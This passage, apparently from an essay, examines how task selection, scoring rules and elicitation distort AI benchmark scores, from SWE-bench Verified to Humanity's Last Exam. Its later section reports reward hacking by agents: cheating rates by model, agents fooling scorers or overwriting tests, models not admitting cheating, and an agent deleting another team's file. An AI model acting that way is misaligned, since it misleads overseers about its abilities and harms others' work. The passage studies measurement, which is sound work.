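| Random: define a range of tasks and draw from it by chance | 17.1% | 7.0% |

(The figure of 39.3 percent adds the benchmarks that relied partly on convenience to those that relied on it wholly. Elsewhere the review gives 27 percent for convenience sampling, so the true share may be lower.)

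Convenience sampling can tilt a benchmark score for reasons unrelated to AI. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American school mathematics competition that many benchmarks reuse. Contestants aren't allowed calculators, so the problem setters choose numbers that are easy to work with. A model's score on these problems would not predict how well it handles larger numbers, which language models have struggled with.

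As a synthesis, the review has the same kind of limits as the hunting surveys. Bean's team started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, a language model cut them to 522, and 29 experts chose and coded the final set. For 46 of the papers, two experts coded independently. Their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, so the percentages are approximate. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, including some of the best known.

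### Filters that raise the score

Most benchmark tasks give the model the facts and the goal, and end when it answers. At work, people often have to find out what a client wants, find the right file and start again when the plan changes. Bean and colleagues found that fewer than 10 percent of benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, while 28.5 percent used only constructed ones, such as invented conversations followed by questions about what each speaker believes.

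Removing the untidy parts of a job usually makes it easier, but not always, because a model being tested generally can't ask a colleague about an unclear instruction as an employee can.

Benchmark makers also have to score the answers, and the cheapest way is by computer. In the same review, 81.3 percent of benchmarks relied at least partly on exact matching, where a computer compares the output with a stored answer, and 40.7 percent used nothing else. This favours questions with one short answer over work such as judging whether a research plan is worth pursuing. Developers can also train models on tasks that a program can check, by letting a model try a problem many times and reinforcing the successful attempts. So models have probably had the most practice at the kinds of task that are most common in benchmarks.

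Using public tasks can also inflate a score. Developers train language models on large amounts of internet text, which may include a benchmark's questions and answers. Researchers call this contamination. A model that has seen the answers can score well without the skill the benchmark is meant to measure. Researchers can check for contamination by writing new questions of the same kind. When they did this for GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic problems, scores fell significantly, which Bean's team considers a likely sign of contamination.

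Keeping the answers secret doesn't solve this completely. When many teams compete on one benchmark for years, they keep the techniques that raise their scores, and some of those techniques will suit the benchmark's tasks better than the work those tasks are meant to represent.

### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified, for a time the standard test of AI programming, has all of these filters. Each task in the original SWE-bench of 2023 comes from one of 12 open-source projects written in the programming language Python. Someone had reported a problem on the website GitHub, and a programmer had fixed it. The model receives the report and the code as it stood before the fix, and has to change the code without seeing the tests. It passes if its change makes the failing tests succeed and breaks nothing that worked before.

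Some SWE-bench tasks had reports too vague to act on, and some had tests that rejected good solutions. OpenAI therefore had experienced programmers review 1,699 of the tasks, with three reviewing each task, and kept 500. OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), also explains that the company cared because it used the ability to complete software tasks unaided as one sign of how risky a model might be.

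The review made the benchmark fairer but less like ordinary programming, because the reviewers removed many of the vague reports that programmers have to deal with in their jobs. All 500 tasks also came from Python projects whose code and fixes were public.

OpenAI stopped using the benchmark 18 months later. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: faulty tests that had survived the review, which push the score down, and contamination. OpenAI first noticed the contamination when its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had identified as almost impossible. In one, from the web framework Django, the tests required an "edit_only" parameter that the problem description did not ask for. The model's written reasoning mentioned that parameter and roughly which version of Django had introduced it.

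To test whether other models contained the same information, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three of them about every task, with up to 15 turns to vary its approach. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a four-line change to an astronomy package, identified the file it was in, and quoted the programmer's comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identifier, reproduced details of the description and the fix. GPT-5 had the solutions and could have revealed hints, so a second model checked the worst cases for them.

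These examples show that the models had seen some of the tasks, but not how much that helped. OpenAI reported that models were more likely to succeed on problems they had seen but gave no estimate of the effect on the score. The 31 tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the best published score had risen in the previous six months (6.0 points, from 74.9 to 80.9 percent). A model that remembered the fixes for those tasks could therefore appear to have made six months of progress.

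Those 31 successes don't necessarily make the score too high. A model that fixed the Django problem correctly but gave the parameter another name would have failed, so memory may have made up for an unfair test. But the benefit goes to whichever model was trained on the most text about Django.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. The same probing found fewer and milder cases there, and no model could produce a complete fix from memory. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own tests of AI models, now labels the older benchmark "flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

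### Keeping only what a model gets wrong

When models answer nearly every question on a test correctly, the test is no longer useful for comparing them. Developers usually respond by writing harder questions, and a quick way to make sure they are hard is to try them on current models and discard any that the models answer correctly. This filter lowers scores unevenly.

Suppose two equally good models each answer 600 of the same 1,000 questions correctly, including 450 that both get right. Only Model A is available when the developers build the benchmark, so they keep only the 400 questions that A missed.

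| | All 1,000 questions | The 400 that A missed |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 600 (60%) | 0 (0%) |
| Model B | 600 (60%) | 150 (37.5%) |

B gets 150 because it answered 150 questions that A did not. If B came out a few months after A, the benchmark would appear to show a leap from zero to more than a third, even though the two models are equally capable.

In general,

B's score = (B's correct answers − answers in common with A) ÷ (all questions − A's correct answers)

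B's score depends as much on how many correct answers it shares with A as on its ability. Suppose a weaker model, C, correctly answers only 500 of the 1,000 questions, but just 300 of those are ones that A also got right. C then scores 200 out of 400, or 50 percent, and beats B. A benchmark filtered on one model gives higher scores to models that differ from it. Models trained on similar text in similar ways will tend to share its failures and score low too.

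In practice, model A would score a little above zero, because language models often give different answers to the same question on different tries. If A has an even chance of answering each of 100 candidate questions correctly, it will miss about 50 of them, and those will go into the benchmark. On the next try, A will answer about 25 of those 50 correctly.

### Humanity's Last Exam

The best-known benchmark built this way is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) explain in *Humanity's Last Exam* that models were scoring above 90 percent on older academic tests, so they invited specialists to write harder questions. They offered a $500,000 prize pool, and co-authorship of the paper to anyone whose question was accepted. Nearly 1,000 people contributed.

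Before a contributor could submit a question, the organisers' system tested it on the leading models GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, plus two more OpenAI models if the question had no pictures. A question with an exact answer passed only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could still pass if one model answered correctly, since that model might have guessed. The system logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed. Experts then reviewed and refined these, and the organisers chose the final set.

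So fewer than one attempt in five got through, and the exam contains almost no questions that the models could answer. But the models could not necessarily answer four fifths of what experts asked, because a contributor could reword a question and try again until the models failed.

Phan and colleagues acknowledged that the low scores at release were "partially by design". They tested eight models on the finished exam, including four that had been on the panel. These are the scores on the questions without pictures, which all eight could attempt.

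| Model | On the panel | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 2.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | 4.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Yes | 4.6% |
| o1 | Yes | 7.8% |
| Grok 2 | No | 3.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | No | 6.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | No | 8.5% |
| o3-mini (high) | No | 13.4% |

The panel's four models averaged 4.8 percent and the others 7.9, as the worked example would predict. Being on the panel doesn't explain very well why o1 scored lower than o3-mini, another OpenAI model released within months of it. Most of o3-mini's lead comes from mathematics and physics, while o1 did better in chemistry and the humanities, where the panel had filtered its answers just as strictly. Grok 2 is a more informative case because it was not on the panel and still got only 3 percent. The questions that six models from three companies had failed were mostly too hard for a seventh model from a fourth company.

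The exam separates strong models from stronger ones, which is mainly what its makers wanted, but its scores are a poor guide to how much expert knowledge models have. Phan's team wrote that low accuracy highlighted "a significant gap" between AI and human experts, but questions chosen because models failed them would show a gap whatever the models knew. The filter also lets through questions with wrong answer keys, since a model that answers them correctly will appear to have failed.

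Scores have climbed steeply since. In November 2025 Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro answered more than a third of the questions without tools, and in April 2026 Anthropic reported more than half for Claude Mythos Preview. The improvement is real, because these models answered questions that no model on the panel could. Its size is harder to interpret, because the filter had set the starting scores near zero. A rise from 5 to 50 percent on this exam could correspond to a much smaller rise on the questions experts would have written if they had not needed to stump the panel.

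The other filters apply here too. The organisers banned open-ended questions and told reviewers to give a zero to anything that began "Give a proof of". They also published the 2,500 questions, so later models may have trained on them. Phan's team kept a private set of questions to detect this. Contamination could therefore raise a model's score on the exam today, and the panel could lower it.

### Sampling paid work

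Some developers have tried to draw their tasks from real work. For the Remote Labor Index, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects that freelancers had already done for pay, including animation, architectural drawings, product design and data analysis. An AI agent, a model that can use a computer to carry out a task in many steps, gets the client's brief and files. Human evaluators count the agent's result as a success if it is at least as good as what the freelancer delivered.

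In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 at a high effort setting, and about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

This rise is better evidence of progress than the one on Humanity's Last Exam. Nobody had filtered the projects to keep the ones AI failed at, so the 2.5 percent measured how little of this work agents could do. The index still leaves out a lot of remote work, including jobs that depend on talking with the client, such as tutoring, or on working in a team. Those jobs would probably have been harder for the agents of 2025, though being able to ask the client a question might also have helped them complete some of the projects they failed.

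To build GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, Patwardhan and colleagues (2025) took the nine sectors that contribute most to the American economy and picked 44 occupations within them that have high total wages and consist mainly of work on a computer. People with long experience in each occupation wrote tasks based on their own work, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals then compared the AI's version with a human expert's without knowing which was which. OpenAI says that having the experts write the tasks privately protects against contamination.

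In 2025, GPT-5 matched or beat the human professional on roughly 40 percent of GDPval tasks, but on fewer than 2 percent of Remote Labor Index projects. Both benchmarks sample paid work and use human judges, yet a reader who knew only one result would have had a very different idea of what the model could do from a reader who knew only the other.

Some of the difference comes from what each team collected. GDPval consists largely of documents, spreadsheets and slides, which language models handle well. The freelance projects include a lot of video, sound and three-dimensional design, and took people longer. GDPval tasks are also more self-contained, because the prompt explains the context. GPT-5 did worse when Patwardhan's team cut that context down so that the model had to work out more, which is direct evidence that self-contained tasks raise the score. The judging also differed, so the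 choice of tasks can't explain the whole gap.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* points out that if two benchmarks measure the same capability, their scores should agree to some degree. By that test, "paid computer work" was several capabilities in 2025, and a model's score depended on the proportion of each in the benchmark.

### Cases that are hard for doctors

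The choice of tasks also affects comparisons between AI and people, and it can do so without changing the AI's score much. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system in which several AI agents question a simulated patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the results for 304 complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and for a set of more typical cases from an emergency department.

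| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex, physicians without reference materials | 83% | 22% | 61 points |
| Complex, physicians with textbooks and online references | 83% | 36% | 47 points |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% | 33 points |

The gap between the AI's score and the physicians' is 14 points smaller on the typical cases than on the complex ones. The AI scores three points lower on the typical cases, and the physicians score 11 points higher. The journal prints the complex cases because they are difficult and instructive for doctors. This selection is the reverse of the filter in Humanity's Last Exam, since it leaves out the cases most doctors would have solved at once. A comparison based on the complex cases will therefore make doctors look worse than they are with ordinary patients.

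Unusual cases can also inflate a score, because a system that suspected a rare disease in everyone would do well on the journal's cases and badly in a clinic. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* asked whether an earlier version of the system was only good at finding rare diseases. The 80 percent accuracy on the emergency cases partly answers this, because it would be hard to reach by suspecting a rare disease in everyone.

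The emergency cases also help check for contamination. The journal's cases are published, so a language model may have been trained on some of them along with the diagnosis. The emergency cases came from MIMIC-IV-ED, according to IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), a Chinese news report. Researchers need approval to use that database of hospital records, so its contents are less likely to have been in the training data. Since the system did nearly as well on those cases, memorization probably doesn't explain much of its 83 percent.

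The physicians worked under conditions that few would accept in a hospital. They were general practitioners and general internists, each working alone, while IT之家 points out that specialists or teams normally handle cases as complex as the journal's. The conditions were stricter in the earlier version. King and Nori (2025) announced in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* that the system diagnosed up to 85 percent of the journal's cases, more than four times the rate of experienced physicians. The Stack reported that those 21 physicians, who averaged 19.9 percent, could not use search engines, textbooks, colleagues or AI.

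In the 2026 study, letting physicians look things up raised their score on the complex cases by 14 points. The AI's lead was also 14 points smaller on typical cases than on complex ones, but the AI stayed far ahead in every comparison. The 33-point lead is the better estimate of its advantage over a lone generalist with an ordinary emergency patient. Nobody has yet measured its advantage over a specialist team. Microsoft plans a study with real patients at a Boston hospital.

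### A list fixed by a neutral rule

It is easy to make AI look as strong or as weak at mathematics as one likes by choosing examples. Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with internal Claude models in November 2026, while P versus NP, an equally famous problem about what computers can solve efficiently, is still open. Neither fact gives a success rate, because calculating one requires a list that includes the failures.

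OpenAI's 6 October release of hundreds of mathematical papers shows how much a success rate depends on which problems are counted. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, tried to find out how many problems the model had attempted. OpenAI had given it about 4,000, and the release covered 372, so the model made progress on about 9 percent. It completely solved 63 percent of the 372, or about 6 percent of all the problems it tried. An earlier OpenAI announcement had given a rate of 45 percent. These figures can all be accurate, since each depends on which problems the company chose to pose and what it counted as solving one.

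Someone outside the company can avoid this tilt by choosing the problems with a rule that ignores which ones AI has solved. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) ranks problems by importance, using language models to compare them in pairs. Leech and colleagues found that OpenAI's release included results on 90 of the 500, or 18 percent.

The date of such a list matters as much as its selection rule. ProofAtlas keeps the ranks within each edition fixed but drops problems with a settled solution from later editions. The 6 October edition has no problems marked as fully resolved. AI scored on the latest edition would therefore appear to have solved almost nothing, for the same reason that model A scored zero on the questions it had missed.

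djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, used a simpler rule and ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, and the earlier record for a single year was four.

The rule can favour problems that suit AI only if papers happen to discuss those problems more, so the 32 percent is hard to attribute to selection. But the figure covers only famous problems. These attract more effort than obscure ones, both from people and from anyone who wants to demonstrate an AI system, and the rate for the thousands of less famous problems could be quite different. This list, too, selects for problems that people have failed to solve. A question that mathematicians settle within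 a year never collects enough mentions to rank, so the count can't be used to compare AI with mathematicians on mathematics in general.

A fixed list is also useful for testing claims about which problems AI solves. One suspicion was that AI mostly finds counterexamples, which are single cases that disprove a general statement and which a computer might find by searching. Among the top 300 problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade. In OpenAI's own selection, the share was 78 of 372, or 21 percent.

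## How scoring rules tilt an AI result

After choosing the tasks, benchmark developers still have to decide what counts as a success. The scorer does the work that coders did in the hunting surveys, and it can make the same two mistakes. It can pass wrong work, much as the 2023 survey coded some societies "yes" without evidence, or it can fail right work. Let s be the share of tasks a model really solves, f the share of right work that the scorer fails, and g the share of wrong work that it passes. Then

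score = s × (1 − f) + (1 − s) × g

Suppose f and g are both 10 percent. A model that solves 10 percent of the tasks scores 18 percent, and a model that solves 90 percent scores 82 percent. The two errors cancel out only for a model that solves half the tasks. A weaker model gains from the scorer's mistakes because most of its work is wrong, while a stronger model loses from them. As models improve, the same scorer can therefore go from overstating their ability to understating it.

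### Tests that pass wrong work

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, a three-part checklist for benchmarks that test AI agents. Task validity means an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the skill the benchmark is meant to measure. Outcome validity means the score correctly shows whether the agent completed the task. The third part covers how openly the developers report their benchmark's weaknesses.

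The team applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had problems with task validity, seven with outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. The table gives the main faults they measured, along with one from CVE-Bench, a hacking benchmark they repaired using the checklist.

| Benchmark | Skill | Fault | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Serving customers | An agent that does nothing passes every impossible request | 38 points too high |
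| SWE-Lancer | Programming | An agent can overwrite the tests | Up to 100% with nothing solved |
| KernelBench | Writing code for graphics chips | Tests vary the numbers in the input but not its shape or layout | About 31 points too high |
| WebArena | Using websites | The scorer ignores irrelevant extra text and accepts some empty replies | 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
| CVE-Bench | Attacking websites | An attack passes if a certain command appears in a log, even if it never ran | 32.5 points too high |
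| OSWorld, browser tasks | Operating a computer | Websites have changed since the developers wrote the checks | 28 points too low |

τ-bench includes some intentionally impossible requests, such as changing a ticket when the airline's rules forbid it. A good agent looks up the rules, refuses and leaves the booking alone. The scorer only checks that the booking is unchanged, so an agent that returns an empty reply passes too. The empty-reply agent scores 38 percent on the airline tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o scored 35 percent.

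The sizes in the table mean different things. The figures for τ-bench and SWE-Lancer are what an agent could score with no skill, and a real agent's score may be much less inflated. The KernelBench figure comes from code that an AI system wrote, so it is better evidence of a wrong result. The OSWorld figure of 28 percent is the largest possible loss, because 13 of the 46 browser tasks were broken and an agent would lose that much only if it could have solved all 13.

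Five of the six faults raise the score, but this doesn't show that benchmarks in general lean that way. It is easy to show that a test is too lenient, because an agent that does nothing will pass it. It is harder to show that a test is too strict, because someone has to solve the task correctly and then see the scorer reject the solution. Researchers who look for faults will therefore find more of the lenient kind.

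Developers can check for both kinds of error before they release a benchmark. An agent that does nothing should score zero, and a set of known correct solutions should score 100 percent. A careful report gives both results. Zhu and colleagues found no acknowledgment of design weaknesses in eight of the ten benchmarks.

### Code that works and code that people would accept

Tests can also be too lenient because they check only part of what makes work good. On SWE-bench Verified, a change to a project's code only has to pass the tests. The project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, also care whether the code is readable and follows the project's conventions. Incorrect code can pass the tests too. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work which found that agents could pass 5.2 percent of the tasks with incorrect code, enough to make 24 percent of the top 50 leaderboard places wrong.

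METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has compared the two standards twice. Its *Research Update* (2025) tested an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the maintainers an average of 1.3 hours each. The agent passed the original programmers' tests 38 percent of the time, plus or minus 19 points. METR's researchers then read 15 of its submissions and judged that none could go into the projects without changes.

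Four of those 15 had passed the tests. One of the four still got the main function wrong, three had formatting or documentation problems, and all four lacked adequate tests of their own. The researchers estimated that fixing a passing submission would take 26 minutes. By that estimate the agent had done most of the job, so for some purposes a score of zero would be as misleading as a pass.

In the follow-up, METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 pull requests (PRs), or proposed code changes, that five AI models had written for SWE-bench Verified tasks. Of these, 265 had passed the tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 changes by human programmers that the projects had accepted, and nobody told them which changes came from AI.

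The maintainers accepted only 68 percent of the human changes. Without this comparison, METR would have blamed the AI for the maintainers' strictness. The models' acceptance rate was 35 points below their test score. METR divided the acceptance rate by 0.68 to allow for the strictness, which shrank the gap to 24 points. After the adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

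The adjustment may be inexact because the human changes were already part of the projects, so a maintainer could have recognised some and judged them more leniently. In that case, 68 percent is too high, and so is the remaining gap. But METR also told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which favoured the AI. The result held even when METR counted as acceptable any change that the maintainers rated as more than 80 percent of the way there.

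METR does not conclude that the models were unable to write acceptable code. Each model had one attempt, while a human programmer usually gets comments from a reviewer and tries again. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. METR also found that acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores. Among only the models that were the best at their release, the difference was 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. The gap between acceptance and test scores is well established, but that error is too large to establish that the gap is growing.

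A model's test score is a fair estimate of how often its code does what the tests require. It overestimates the share of a programmer's work that the model can finish, so a report should state which of the two it measured.

### Tests and answer keys that fail right work

Strict tests can instead make scores too low. A programmer who fixes a fault writes tests for that particular fix. OpenAI explains that such tests can be too strict for a benchmark because they don't define what every valid solution must do, so a model that solves the problem another way can fail. In mathematics, Zhu and colleagues cite a finding that unstated assumptions about answer format also lowered scores, by 5.3 percent.

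METR looked for this error in its second study by having maintainers review 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks. The tests had wrongly rejected good work on only one task. With so small a sample, though, the true rate could be as high as about 19 percent, so the result doesn't conflict much with OpenAI's finding that faulty tests remained in the benchmark.

A wrong answer key usually hurts the models that know the most. If a question has a short exact answer and the key is wrong, a model that knows the right answer fails. A model that doesn't know it fails too, because it is unlikely to guess the key's wrong answer.

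FutureHouse, a company that builds AI tools for scientific research, compared the official chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam with published literature. It found that about 29 percent were incorrect or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The exam's organisers then checked questions in these fields and health, and put the rate at 18 percent, or 25 percent if one expert's disagreement was enough to count against an answer.

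If 29 percent of the answer keys are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score only 71 percent on those questions. Two models that answer 80 and 40 percent correctly will score about 57 and 28, so the gap shrinks from 40 points to 28. A model can score higher if it repeats a common mistake that the question's writer also believed, or if it has memorised the published key. If FutureHouse's rate is right, a score well above 71 percent would be a sign of one or the other.

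The exam's filter kept the questions that models got wrong, which raised the share of questions with wrong answer keys. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong keys, and the models answer 80 percent of the other 950 correctly. The filter removes 760 correctly keyed questions and leaves 190, along with all 50 that have wrong keys. The share of wrong keys rises from 5 percent to 21 percent. Expert reviewers could have removed those questions afterwards, but Phan and colleagues did not require them to check an answer fully if that would take more than five minutes.

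*HLE-Verified* (2026) checks and revises the exam and puts disputed questions in a separate set. It reports that the faults distort both accuracy and calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. A model that is certain of a correct answer looks overconfident if the key is wrong. Reports on such exams should give the error rate in a random sample of keys, because it also shows the highest score that knowledge alone can earn.

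### "The Illusion of Thinking"

An Apple paper, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), led to the best-known dispute over whether a scoring rule had made AI look less capable than it was. The paper tested reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. It used puzzles because they can be made larger without changing their rules.

In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks need 31 moves and ten need 1,023. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is there too. The other two puzzles involve swapping rows of checkers and rearranging stacks of blocks.

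The models had to write out every move. A program checked the list, and one illegal move meant failure. The team took 25 samples from each model at each size and let the main models write up to 64,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write).

Accuracy fell to nearly zero once a puzzle passed a certain size, which was around eight disks for the Tower of Hanoi. As the puzzles approached that size, the models began to write less reasoning, though they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution method did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had failed to develop general problem-solving abilities.

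Lawsen (2025) replied within days with *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment that the model Claude Opus largely wrote. The most damaging objection was that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people, yet the team had scored the models as failing those puzzles. Lawsen also calculated that a move takes about ten tokens, so a full solution for more than 12 or 13 disks would exceed the limit. When Lawsen instead asked several models for a short program to print the 15-disk solution, they got it right very often, in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen admitted running too few trials for firm statistics.

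The Apple team revised the paper to drop the Tower of Hanoi with more than 12 disks and River Crossing with six or more pairs, and argued that their main finding still held. They were right that these corrections barely affect it, because the impossible puzzles had added failures only at sizes above those where the models were already failing. For example, the models failed River Crossing with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves.

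The token limit doesn't explain the failures at eight disks either, since the 255 moves take only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen conceded that most models failed well before they reached the limit, but argued that they cut their answers short on purpose. One model wrote "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". In the revised paper, however, the first wrong move with eight disks typically came around move 40, and a model that stops early produces an incomplete list rather than an illegal move.

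All-or-nothing scoring is a more likely explanation for part of the collapse. Suppose a model gets each token right 99.9 percent of the time and never corrects a mistake. It will solve the five-disk puzzle 73 percent of the time, the eight-disk puzzle 8 percent of the time and the ten-disk puzzle almost never. The score drops steeply even though the model's accuracy per token stays the same. This can't be the whole explanation, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes made its first mistake earlier with 12 disks than with ten, and a constant error rate would not produce that.

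Leading models of early 2025 did make mistakes when they carried out long procedures by hand. Researchers still dispute whether this is a failure to reason. Shojaee and colleagues defended the ban on programs by comparing it to a mathematics exam that forbids software. They also pointed out that programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data, so writing one might only test memory. That is a good objection to Lawsen's test, because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise for programming students. But Shojaee and colleagues' own experiment weakens the claim about problem-solving. If a model fails even when given the method, the difficulty is at least partly in carrying out the steps, which a program would do for it.

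### One success in ten, or ten out of ten

DeepSeek-R1, one of the models Apple tested, solved the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi in 18.2 percent of its attempts. Whether that means it "can" solve the puzzle depends on the success rate required. Whether a society was coded as having women hunters also depended on a threshold, which in that case was a single report.

AI researchers use two measures with confusingly similar names. For a task that a model solves with probability p on each independent try,

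pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds

pass^k = pᵏ, the chance that all k tries succeed

| Success rate per try | pass@10 | pass^10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 1 in 10 billion |
| 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 90% | Almost 100% | 35% |
| 99% | Almost 100% | 90% |

A model with a 10 percent success rate can thus score 65 percent or almost zero for the same answers. Pass@k measures whether the model can find a solution at all. It suits problems where a person or a computer can pick out the right answer from the wrong ones, such as mathematical proofs that a computer can check. It also suits some questions about risk, because an attacker may need to break into a system only once. Pass^k measures whether a user can rely on the model every time, which matters more if the model handles refunds or deletes files.

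Nobody can calculate either measure from a benchmark's average score alone. Suppose a model averages 50 percent. If it has an even chance on every task, its pass@10 is 99.9 percent and its pass^10 is 0.1 percent. If it always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest, both are 50 percent. Testers have to repeat each task. If a model succeeds in c of n tries at a task, the best estimates are

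pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k tries out of n. With one success in ten tries, pass@5 is 1 − 126 ÷ 252, or 50 percent. A tester averages these estimates over all the tasks.

Pass@k can only raise a score relative to the single-try average, and pass^k does the opposite. Both are legitimate, but a report that uses either should state k and give the single-try average, so that readers can see how much of the result comes from the scoring rule.

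### Runs in which the model cheated

Some agents pass a test by fooling the scorer or breaking the task's rules, which researchers call reward hacking. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched a public record of its safety tests, one of which measures how often agents do this in 25 scenarios. The table combines figures from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* with figures reported in Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026).

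| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The margins are wide (1.2 to 7.8 percent for Claude Opus 5.5), so the order near the top is uncertain, but the difference between the top and the bottom is far too large to be due to chance.

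A tester has to decide how to count runs in which the model cheated. Suppose a model passes 60 of 100 tasks but cheats on ten of those 60. Its score is 60 percent if the cheating runs count as successes, 50 percent if they count as failures, and 56 percent (50 of 90) if the tester leaves them out.

Counting the ten tasks on which the model cheated as successes overstates its skill, while counting them as failures may understate it, because the model might have solved some of them honestly. Leaving them out assumes that the model would have done as well on those tasks as on the rest, so the result will still be too high if models cheat mostly when they are stuck. METR left such runs out of its 2025 study after finding that the agent had sometimes looked up the human programmer's solution online.

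The choice matters most when comparing models that cheat at very different rates. Suppose Gray Swan's rates applied to another benchmark where GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash both scored 70 percent. Astra's score without cheating would be at least 69.2 percent, while Flash's could be as low as 7.2 percent. The rates won't carry over exactly, partly because Gray Swan's definition of cheating covers more than fooling a scorer. It includes a case where an agent that had to free up space on a shared system deleted a file another team was using.

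The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) used a language model as a monitor to look for cheating in its tests of hacking skill. It treats the rates as lower limits because the monitor can miss cases. *最新安全评估报告：GPT、Claude五款模型集体作弊，GPT-5.4比例最高* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report on the study, gives rates of attempted cheating from 7.8 percent for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4, or 67 of 475 runs. The models did not always admit to cheating when the researchers asked. In one run, the testers had accidentally made a task impossible and the model searched the open internet for a way through, so a faulty task can cause cheating as well as a wrong score.

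People can check what an automated monitor flags, as the American standards agency NIST did in its own review, but this removes only false alarms and doesn't find the cases the monitor missed. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants opportunities to cheat in a set of programming tasks, so that a program can detect when a model uses one. This gives a reliable count of how often models use the planted cheats, although a model may still find others.

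A careful report gives the number of cheating runs, explains how the testers looked for them, and shows the score with those runs counted as successes and with them counted as failures. According to the Chinese report, AISI has people read through the runs before it publishes a capability result, to make sure cheating hasn't affected it.

### How hard the tester tried

The last choice is how much help to give the model. A language model needs software around it to run commands, open files and keep track of a long job. Testers also decide how many tokens it may use and how much time to spend improving its instructions. Researchers call this work elicitation.

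Too little elicitation makes a model look weaker than it is. METR used only basic tools for its 2025 study, and warned that better software or instructions might have produced much better results. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a critical forum post, argues that much of the practical progress during 2025 came from products such as Claude Code and Codex, which wrap a model in better tools, and that METR does not test with them. The complaint is too sweeping, since METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) links to a note on measurements made with both products. But any tester who keeps the same simple tools for years will miss improvements that come from better tools.

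Too much elicitation can mislead as well. If a developer spends weeks adjusting instructions to one benchmark, the score will be higher than ordinary users can expect on their own work. That is a bigger concern for a company deciding whether to buy the model than for someone testing whether it could be dangerous, for whom a score that is too low is worse because an attacker may try harder than the tester did.

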